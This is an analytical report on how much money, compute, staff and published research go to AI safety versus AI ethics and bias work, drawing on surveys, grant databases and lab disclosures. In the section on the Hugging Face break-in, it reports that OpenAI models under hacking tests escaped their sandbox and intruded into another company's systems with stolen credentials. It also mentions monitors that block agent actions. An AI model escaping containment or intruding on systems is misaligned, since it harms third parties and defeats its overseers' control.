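*The AI ethics trust engine*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value in October 2025, reports on a survey of 915 executives in 18 industries. It found that companies spent 7% of their AI budgets on AI ethics in 2024 and expected to spend 8.6% in 2025. This spending includes training, tools, staff, consultants and research.

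This survey defines AI ethics broadly, listing fairness alongside privacy, robustness, transparency, environmental sustainability, "value alignment", technology misuse and several other issues. IBM estimates that AI makes up 10–12% of companies' spending on information technology. A company with a $1 billion technology budget would therefore spend $7 million to $8.4 million on all of these issues. The survey doesn't show how much of that goes to fairness.

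The report includes one case that looks like fair-lending work. A financial firm reviewed all 165 inputs of a credit-scoring model used to price loans and removed three because it could find no causal link between them and a borrower's ability to repay. The firm considered this AI ethics work. Another firm could do the same review, pay for it out of its compliance budget and report no spending on AI ethics.

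IBM sells AI software and consulting. Its ethics board sponsored the research, and a joint laboratory of IBM and the University of Notre Dame helped fund it. According to the report, companies in the top quarter for ethics spending had 30% higher operating profit from AI than those in the bottom quarter. This is a correlation, and companies with more experience of AI may both earn more from it and spend more on ethics. The report also emphasizes that companies had planned to spend only 4.3% in 2024, but that figure came from an earlier survey, so part of the increase could be due to different people answering.

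Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, gives dollar amounts from a survey that HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations responded between December 2025 and January 2026, through people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment. The survey did not cover China. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject.

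Organisations in the survey reported what they expected to invest in putting responsible AI into practice, for example by hiring specialists, building or buying technical systems, and paying for legal services. Most companies with revenue under $1 billion expected to invest less than $5 million. Among those with at least $30 billion, 41% expected to invest $25 million or more, and 22% had budgeted $50 million or more. For a company of that size, $50 million is less than 0.2% of revenue. These figures are plans, and the survey did not compare them with actual spending.

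As in IBM's survey, fairness is only part of the total, and probably a small part. 22% of organisations told Stanford HAI and McKinsey they were actively working to reduce risks to equity and fairness, down from 29% a year earlier, while 71% were working on inaccurate output and 61% on cybersecurity.

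## How much do philanthropies and governments give to each kind of work?

Foundations publish many of their individual grants, so outsiders can add them up. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory for people seeking grants, covers 13 funders of AI safety. The amounts it lists total about $566 million for 2025, and its forecasts for 2026 total about $1.85 billion. Spending on bias work is harder to total because foundations often fund it through larger programmes on democracy, jobs or civil rights.

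### What the alignment money pays for

Most alignment research falls into four categories. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to work out how it reaches an answer. They might look for an internal pattern that appears when the model states something false, then suppress the pattern and see whether the model's answers change. Oversight researchers study how people can check a system that outperforms them, for example by having a second model point out specific flaws that a person can verify. Evaluations, such as tests for deception, measure what a model can do and tends to do. Theorists try to prove when a training method will produce a system that does what its developers intend.

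The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the funder's biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving for rigorous alignment research. Coefficient Giving also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

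Grant totals for "AI safety" overstate what foundations give to safety research, because the grants also pay for many other things. Coefficient is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, according to Manifund. Of these, 95 went to people changing careers and averaged about $59,000, while the rest averaged about $3,000. Other funders support campaigns for new laws.

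### From $1.75 million to $111 million

The earliest detailed count, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. It covered organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk (human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) from superintelligent machines. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all of this work in 2014. The count left out near-term AI policy, and research on auditing, transparency or verification that was not aimed at reducing this risk.

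The survey was meant to count money when researchers spent it. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a charity, awarded grants in 2015, and the survey assumed that researchers spent none of that money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. It also included people at companies, using a rough estimate of $300,000 each for salary, overheads and compute. A researcher who left a poorly funded charity for OpenAI could therefore add about ten times as much to the survey's total without doing any more work. Several key researchers made such moves in 2016, so spending probably grew faster than research effort.

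Later totals mostly count grants in the year they were awarded. Adding up the main funders' grants for 2024 gives about $111 million for work on risks from advanced AI, excluding fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. That total includes $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, based on the grants in its public database by January 2025. But Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now says it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations). Using that figure instead would raise the 2024 total to about $216 million.

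The gap probably comes from a broader definition and from grants that appeared in the database late or not at all. Coefficient's figures, which use the same categories in both years, slightly more than doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Comparing the $111 million with Manifund's $566 million for 2025 would instead suggest that giving grew fivefold in a year.

### Giving in 2025 and 2026

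The table shows Manifund's figures and what its 2026 forecasts are based on.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Funder's upper limit for all its causes |
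| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Funder's target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Results of its main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Funder's forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
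| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Mostly partial-year totals |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million | |

The forecasts for the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis add up to $650 million, more than a third of the 2026 total. Each is an estimate, a target or an upper limit. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". It had not published a list of the grants by 1 November. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, so some of the money may go to work on near-term harms.

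Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million, or 72%, of the 2025 total. Manifund calculated that figure by adding the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for opportunities in global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Coefficient's own figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding is $351 million. In mid-October, the public lists were missing some 2026 grants, including the $160 million grant to Resolution. They showed $287 million for the year so far, but Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone.

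Until 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned each of the 89 organisations the fund recommended in 2025 to one or two causes, and found that 86% of about $34 million, or about $29 million, went to AI. Manifund instead counts the fund's whole $35 million as AI safety. In 2026, the fund's main round recommended $63.1 million, with $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

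Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also supply most of Coefficient's money, so the funders in the table are less independent than they look. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations could shrink several of these budgets at once.

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave just over $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. It has since added 21 projects but has not published their cost. Three more calls for proposals closed between May and August 2026, but the foundation had not announced any winners by November, so the $20 million forecast is mostly a guess.

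### Where the sums go wrong

Adding up both funders' lists of grants and recipients' announcements counts the same money twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces a research organisation's funding for 2025 and names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as major supporters.

Pooled funds can also lead to double counting. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that combines money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with money from foundations and from Tallinn. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that more than $200 million of the funding it directed that year, across all its causes, came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Those donors may report the same gifts. Manifund says that some rows of its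 table overlap, but thinks this makes little difference to the total.

Multi-year grants distort the annual figures, and in a year of fast growth the total awarded can far exceed what researchers are spending. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is trying to deceive its operators. Counting both this grant and Epoch AI's $68 million over three years when Coefficient makes them adds $138 million to the 2026 total. If the two organisations spend the money evenly, it pays for about $58 million of work a year.

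Other money is missing from the public lists. Manifund also runs Trace, a database of $3.5 billion in AI safety grants. Manifund fills gaps in the data with its own estimates and relies mostly on AI to label each grant's cause. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace identifies individual grants for only 9% of the fund's estimated $47 million.

Coefficient also invests in companies that work on AI or biosecurity. By default, it donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it does not profit from its own policy work. An investment in AI safety can therefore appear in the records as a gift to fight malaria.

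Some organisations work on several causes, so anyone counting AI safety funding has to decide how much of their funding to include. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a contractor's notes from a project to map the field, gives the example of Non-Trivial, which supports young people's research on climate, global health, biosecurity and AI. An estimated 10–25% of its funding and effort goes to AI risk. Counting the whole organisation as AI safety would overstate its contribution by a factor of four to ten.

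### Government money

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, judging by ABC News' comparison with its American counterpart. The institute spends part of it testing models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, which is safety research but not alignment research. Its main fund for outside alignment work is the Alignment Project, which Manifund puts at over £27 million. The project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. Their individual contributions are not public, so it is unclear how much of the £27 million is government money.

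In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised compute that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That would be $50 million a year, more than the whole Alignment Project, but the compute may cost NVIDIA much less to supply.

The American centre gets only $10 million a year, but other US agencies pay for university research. AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), funds work on interpretability, control and robustness. Its latest call offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million. An earlier NSF programme on safe machine learning had $20 million for 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so adding public and private grants together could count that $5 million twice.

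These lists contain little information about China. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety groups there have almost no money, partly because charities must accept government supervision and Communist Party leadership. Funding therefore depends largely on the state, so a database of Western foundations would miss nearly all of it.

### How many people work on AI safety

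In the most recent published count of the whole AI safety field, from September 2025, the total was equivalent to about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. About 620 did technical research at 68 organisations, and 489 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks at 45. The count started from a list of organisations compiled with web searches and an AI research tool. The staff numbers are estimates based on the organisations' websites, adjusted for organisations that work only partly on AI safety.

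The list overcounts in some places and undercounts in others. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley with 10 technical staff, although a researcher there estimated 18. It also misses many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label.

Some of the people in the count could just as well be counted under AI ethics. The count includes 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which are better known for work on AI's effects on society. Another 25 are at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where one researcher thought only about a quarter of the work was relevant to advanced AI. Moving all three groups to the ethics column would cut the non-technical total by 11%.

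The count includes 85 technical safety staff across the frontier labs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is probably far too low. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the data company Glass.ai, using a broader definition, found 373 safety staff at those three labs and xAI, and that the three labs said even this figure was too low.

MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, paid for a new count of staff and spending in spring 2026. The contractor who gathered the data noticed that one person held senior positions at four organisations, so adding up staff lists would count that person four times.

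### Bias and public-interest AI

The largest pledge on the bias and content-moderation side is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, launched in October 2025. They pledged $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, for work on democracy, education, culture, work and security. Bias research can qualify under several of these priorities, but so can projects on artists' rights or retraining workers. If a fifth of the money went to work on bias, that would be $20 million a year.

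Several of the same foundations had already joined a pledge of more than $200 million for public-interest AI in November 2023. The two pledges add up to $700 million, but that total could be too high if the second pledge includes grants the foundations had already planned.

In 2019 the NSF and Amazon began a programme offering $20 million over three years, half from each, for university research on fairness in AI. Nearly all of this money, about $6.7 million a year, counts as funding for bias research. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, mentioning diversity, equity and inclusion, and misinformation. This made research on discrimination by algorithms an obvious target. Courts later ordered some grants restored. The losses to AI bias research are hard to measure because the affected projects could be in computing, education or social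 science.

The British government's Fairness Innovation Challenge offered £400,000 when it opened in 2023, about one-seventieth of the Alignment Project's funding. Public research funders also gave £31 million to Responsible AI UK, a university-led programme whose many topics include fairness, so this comparison overstates the gap.

Alignment funding is better documented, mainly because a few specialised funders provide most of the money and groups such as Manifund track them. A foundation with broad interests may not label its AI grants as AI. For example, Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss how to reduce AI risks. The foundation filed the $300,000 grant from 2025 under "Special Initiatives" and the $150,000 grant from 2026 under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights,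 and Governance". Someone searching its democracy and rights grants would find the second one and could easily count it as public-interest work.

This difference in record-keeping probably makes bias work look smaller than it is. AI safety would receive 85% of the combined total of Manifund's $566 million and Humanity AI's $100 million a year. But Manifund's figure covers most of the known specialist funders, while Humanity AI's covers one coalition and leaves out its members' other grants, other foundations and all public programmes. The comparison may also overstate funding for bias work, because most of Humanity AI's money may go to other causes. We can't tell how far these errors cancel out without a grant-by-grant list for bias work like the one Manifund keeps for safety.

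## What share of their compute and staff do frontier labs give to safety?

Unlike foundations, frontier labs seldom quantify their own safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given percentages for compute, and Glass.ai has estimated how many people work on safety at four labs. The figures range from about 3% to 20%, largely because each is a percentage of something different.

### Anthropic's week in July

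The most useful figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. During the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work here means alignment research, interpretability, evaluations and similar work. This is fairly close to safety research in the narrow sense, although "evaluations" could include some tests for bias. The total covers only research compute, so it excludes the compute used to answer customers' questions.

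To calculate safety's share of its research compute, Anthropic had to classify projects that serve both safety and capabilities. Soni's Reuters story, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that the company counted compute that advanced both equally as capability work. Anthropic therefore calls its figures conservative.

Suppose a lab uses a million chip-hours on research in a week: 60,000 on safety, 40,000 on projects that advance safety and capability equally, and 900,000 on capability. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6%. Counting half of the mixed chip-hours as safety would give 8%, and counting all of them would give 10%.

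A week is also a short sample. Training a large model can occupy many of a lab's chips for weeks or months, so the safety share depends on whether a big run is under way. If the imaginary lab used another 500,000 chip-hours for a training run the next week, its safety share would fall from 6% to 4% (60,000 ÷ 1,500,000) without any cut to safety work.

Anthropic warns that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. The 6% may therefore understate safety's share of staff time and money.

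Compute is easier to verify than the alternatives. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor could check from a lab's records how many chip-hours a project used, but deciding whether the project was safety work takes more judgement. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes standard rules for making that decision. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor figures like these.

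### How news reports misread the two percentages

The 12% is a share of a smaller total than the 6% is, because it covers only the compute for AI-driven research, which is one part of all research compute. The two figures therefore can't be added together or treated as the ends of a range.

The two figures do imply that AI-driven research used no more than half of Anthropic's research compute. If it had used more, its 12% safety share alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. The table shows what they imply for the rest of the company's research at three possible sizes.

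| AI-driven research, as a share of research compute | Safety work within it, as a share of all research compute | Safety share of the remaining research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

In every case, the safety share is lower in human-led research. This may be because people lead most of the large training runs, which are capability work, and not because people at Anthropic care less about safety than its agents do.

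Ghaffary reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* gave the same range. Both reports presented a share of research compute as a share of all compute, which makes the safety effort look larger than it is. They also confused safety research with monitoring.

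The 6% and 12% figures do not measure the cost of monitoring, which Anthropic covers in another part of its disclosure. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent can carry it out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. A second system looks through the agents' records afterwards and sends about 100,000 a week for further automated review. People see only about 50 of those.

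EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) makes a different mistake by treating the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. This implies that people directed the other 88%, but the real figures are also consistent with an AI-driven share of 40%.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, to finding ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It set up a group called the Superalignment team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do this work.

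The words "secured by then" matter because a lab's compute can grow very quickly. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the pledge would have amounted to 20 units, or five a year over four years. If the company was using 200 units a year by 2025, five units would have been 2.5% of that year's use. Press accounts often omit the "secured by then" condition, including Mint, which describes the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

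OpenAI never kept the promise and turned down the team's requests for compute, according to an investigation by Fortune (2024). Fortune's sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Fortune. The sources were unnamed, but Leike made a similar complaint in public after resigning in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it.

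In December 2023 the team published experiments in getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Fortune that a shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. Safety research generally needs little compute, but there are exceptions. A low compute share, such as Anthropic's 6%, could therefore mean that researchers did not need more, that they asked for more and did not get it, or some of each.

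### The Hugging Face break-in and the price of monitoring

OpenAI's next set of numbers followed a security failure. In July 2026 the company was testing its models' hacking ability in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate programs from other computers. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models were responsible.

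Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the break-in "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Then, on 7 August, an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, got strong results in internal tests. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

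OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results developers want. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new monitoring system for the riskiest work. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for this monitoring.

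The 20% applies only to the work that the system monitors. If a job uses 100 chip-hours, checking it takes about 20 more. If a lab uses 100 units of compute and monitors a quarter of its work, monitoring adds five units, or 4.8% of the new total of 105. Even if the lab monitored everything, monitoring would use 20 units out of 120, or 16.7%.

This overhead also supports different work from the Superalignment team's. Monitors safeguard the models a lab already has, while the team was meant to work out how to align much more capable ones. The two 20% figures, three years apart, cover different kinds of work and are percentages of different totals, so a headline that puts them side by side could wrongly suggest that OpenAI had finally honoured its pledge.

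Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety. A pause in training frees up chips, but they do not necessarily go to safety researchers. OpenAI said the pause had not halted all research and that some work had resumed under stronger controls.

After the 7 August results, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that over the following week, the number of chips allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

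These percentages imply that, out of every 100 units of chips in the analysis, Astra-class models had about 25.5 at the start and other models had 74.5. Astra-class models then lost 15.1 units (59.2%) and other models gained 12.8 (17.2%), so the total dropped by only about 2%. Some of the 12.8 units may have gone to safety research on those other models, but the figures are broken down by model, not by purpose. The main drawback of the restriction was probably the delay to Astra, which a compute share does not measure.

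### 373 people out of 11,000

In the best-known estimate of labs' safety staff, the firm Glass.ai counted 373 people at four labs, about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Glass.ai made the count for the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson after the labs declined to supply their own numbers. Olson (2026) published the result in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

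Glass.ai used software to collect the names from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. It defined safety broadly, to include people who align models with human values, keep systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from drawing users into psychosis. The last group works on near-term harms, so the count of 373 includes people who are not safety researchers in the narrow sense.

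The method leads to both overcounting and undercounting. Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Many of these people are not employees, so including them inflates the count. AI labs also give many researchers the title "member of technical staff". Glass.ai tried to include those who worked on safety, but it would have missed anyone whose public profile did not mention safety.

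OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low but declined to supply better ones. xAI did not reply. Anthropic gave the most specific objection, saying that Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff at the company "materially understates" the number of people whose main job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

Anthropic has a point, because a member of its training team who picks data to make a model more honest is doing alignment work but might have a job title that mentions only training. But a company can use the same argument to count almost anyone as safety staff. If Glass.ai had missed as many people as it found, the share would be 6.8%, and outsiders can't tell whether that is closer to the truth than Glass.ai's own figure without data from the labs.

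Safety's 3.4% share of staff and 6% share of compute don't show that safety researchers use more than their share of chips, because the two percentages are based on different kinds of totals. The 11,000 staff include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, while Anthropic's compute figure covers only research. If 4,000 of the 11,000 did technical work, including all 373 safety staff, safety's share of technical staff would be 9.3%.

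The count gives only an upper limit for Google DeepMind. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 leaves 254 people at the other three labs. Even if all 254 worked at Google DeepMind, they would make up 6.4% of its roughly 4,000 employees. The count did not cover Meta.

Headcount is also a poor measure of results. Olson says that a core team of about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's research on protein folding, which won its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. One person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. A small safety team may do important work, but the Superalignment team's experience suggests that such a team also needs enough compute from the company.

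### Anthropic moves more than 100 people

Anthropic's numbers have changed since the Glass.ai count. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. It had already moved dozens, mostly from the teams that train its models and run them for users. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also delaying the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

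Another 100 people would nearly double Anthropic's safety staff if Glass.ai's figure of 119 was roughly right. If that figure was far too low, as Anthropic said, the increase would be proportionally smaller, for example 25% if Anthropic had 400 safety staff. Anthropic has probably also hired people since March.

The transfers cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards together, and security may account for a good part of them. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, was replacing outside software with its own, and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Better security makes it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a dangerous model. It also protects Anthropic's trade secrets from competitors, so the company would have reason to pay for much of it even if it weren't concerned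 about catastrophic risks.

All of these moves came after the July week that Anthropic used for its compute figures. The share of its compute going to safety has probably risen since then, because the new staff will need chips and the delayed training run will not use any until January. But Anthropic could give much of the spare compute to other capability research, as happened at OpenAI.

### What the figures leave mixed together

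| Figure | What it counts | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026: 6% | Alignment, interpretability, evaluations and similar work | Compute for all AI research in one week |
| Anthropic, July 2026: 12% | The same | Compute for AI-driven research in that week |
| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% (promised) | Alignment of superintelligent AI | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years |
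| OpenAI, August 2026: about 20% | Monitoring of the riskiest work | Compute cost of the monitored work |
| Glass.ai, March 2026: 3.4% | Safety in a broad sense, including security and users' mental health | All staff at four labs |

Of these figures, only OpenAI's 2023 pledge was solely for alignment research, and the company did not fulfil it. Anthropic's 6% combines alignment with evaluations, some of which test for misuse, and Anthropic's staff transfers combine alignment with safeguards and security. None of the figures shows how much goes to bias, and a figure that covers only research may entirely exclude the toxicity filters in a lab's products.

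A standard disclosure format would help with part of this. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that labs publish a breakdown of all their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. The breakdown would list safeguard classifiers separately from research. Each lab would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities, so that readers could judge whether the label was fair.

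In their invented example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 21% for serving customers. The remaining 7% is idle. If all the "other research" is about safety, the lab could correctly say that safety gets 5.9% of its research compute (4 ÷ 68) or 4% of all its compute. It could also count the classifiers as safety and say 8% of all its compute.

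Even this form would not show the split between alignment and bias. A study of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to some groups would go under "other research" along with a study of deception. If the bias study also made the model more capable, it would count as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's rules and be left out of the safety figure.

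## What do published papers show about the balance between safety and ethics?

Companies keep most of their safety and bias budgets private, so several groups have counted published papers to compare the amount of safety research with the amount of ethics research. In one count, safety made up 34% of the two fields' combined papers from 2020 to 2025. In another, it made up 49%, mainly because that survey defined safety more broadly.

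### What paper counts miss

The number of papers would be a good proxy for spending if a paper cost about the same in each field and researchers in both published equally often. If each field published 100 papers, but a safety paper cost $500,000 in salaries and compute and an ethics paper cost $150,000, safety would have 50% of the papers and 77% of the money ($50 million of $65 million). The real costs are unknown, and either field's papers could cost more. According to Silva and Oduro, ethics papers are about ten times as likely as safety papers to study people, which requires recruiting participants. Safety experiments, however, may need more compute.

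The number of published papers can be a poor guide to spending, as content moderation shows. TikTok alone says it spends $2 billion a year on trust and safety. Yet *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports only four papers on moderation and filtering among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities. Two of the four are about how Google checks advertisements. The search covered only language models and similar systems, so it left out research on older kinds of moderation software.

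Some safety work never reaches a conference. Juric, Sandic and Brcic noted in *AI safety* (2020) that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its research, for security reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) that safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that new results often appear as preprints or blog posts. Ethics has at least two dedicated conferences, FAccT and AIES. A survey of conference papers therefore covers the main outlets for ethics but only some of those for safety.

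Paper counts are also weak evidence of what safety funders are doing. In a separate count at two machine-learning conferences in 2026, only 150 of 954 safety papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. The 150 is a minimum because the list of organisations was incomplete, but most of the papers probably came from university and company researchers with other funding. The number of papers could therefore double without any increase in safety grants.

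### Safety's growth at ten conferences

Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. About 77% came from four machine-learning conferences, 21% from three conferences on language processing and 2.5% from three on ethics. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, and general machine learning.

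The model's instructions were to label uncertain cases as ethics or safety, because a later stage could remove mistakes. It kept 8,374 papers, or 12.1% of the total. A newer version of the model then rated how central the ethics or safety concern was to each paper and removed those that mentioned it only in passing, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the same period, from 318 (4.6%) to 1,213 (6.0%), so the counts alone cannot show that safety research displaced ethics research.

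Safety's share of papers has probably kept growing. In the separate count, which covers three of the same machine-learning conferences, safety made up 6.1% of papers in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. Both counts used similar definitions and models from the same family, so they likely share some errors.

Safety led ethics by only 69 papers in 2025, so the accuracy of the labels matters. Silva and Oduro had Gemma 4, a model from another company, relabel samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep in the first stage and 85% of the time on which to confirm in the second.

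Those percentages make the models look better than they are, because two labellers who both say "yes" to most papers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In the second stage, chance would produce agreement of about 72%, so kappa is (85 − 72) ÷ (100 − 72), or 0.46, which is moderate on the usual scale. Kappa for the first stage was 0.89, which is very high.

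One of the two researchers also reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, and sided with the main model in 96 of 131. The researcher sided with it in 29 of 34 second-stage cases, but only 12 of 30 first-stage cases. In the other 18 first-stage cases, the main model had kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped. Nobody checked this researcher's labels, and the method could not catch papers that both models got wrong.

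With errors of this size, we can't be sure that safety overtook ethics in 2025, because its lead was only 69 papers. But labelling errors are much too small to explain the 13-fold rise in safety's share since 2020. Safety's lead is also clear at the seven conferences that do not specialise in ethics, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers in 2025, giving safety 60% of the combined total.

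### What the papers are about

The table shows how Silva and Oduro divided each field. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.

| Ethics topic | Share of ethics papers | Safety topic | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 42% | Interpretability | 35% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 23% | Red-teaming | 19% |
| Information, society and values | 17% | Alignment training | 18% |
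| Accountability, participation, governance and auditing | 18% | All other topics | 28% |

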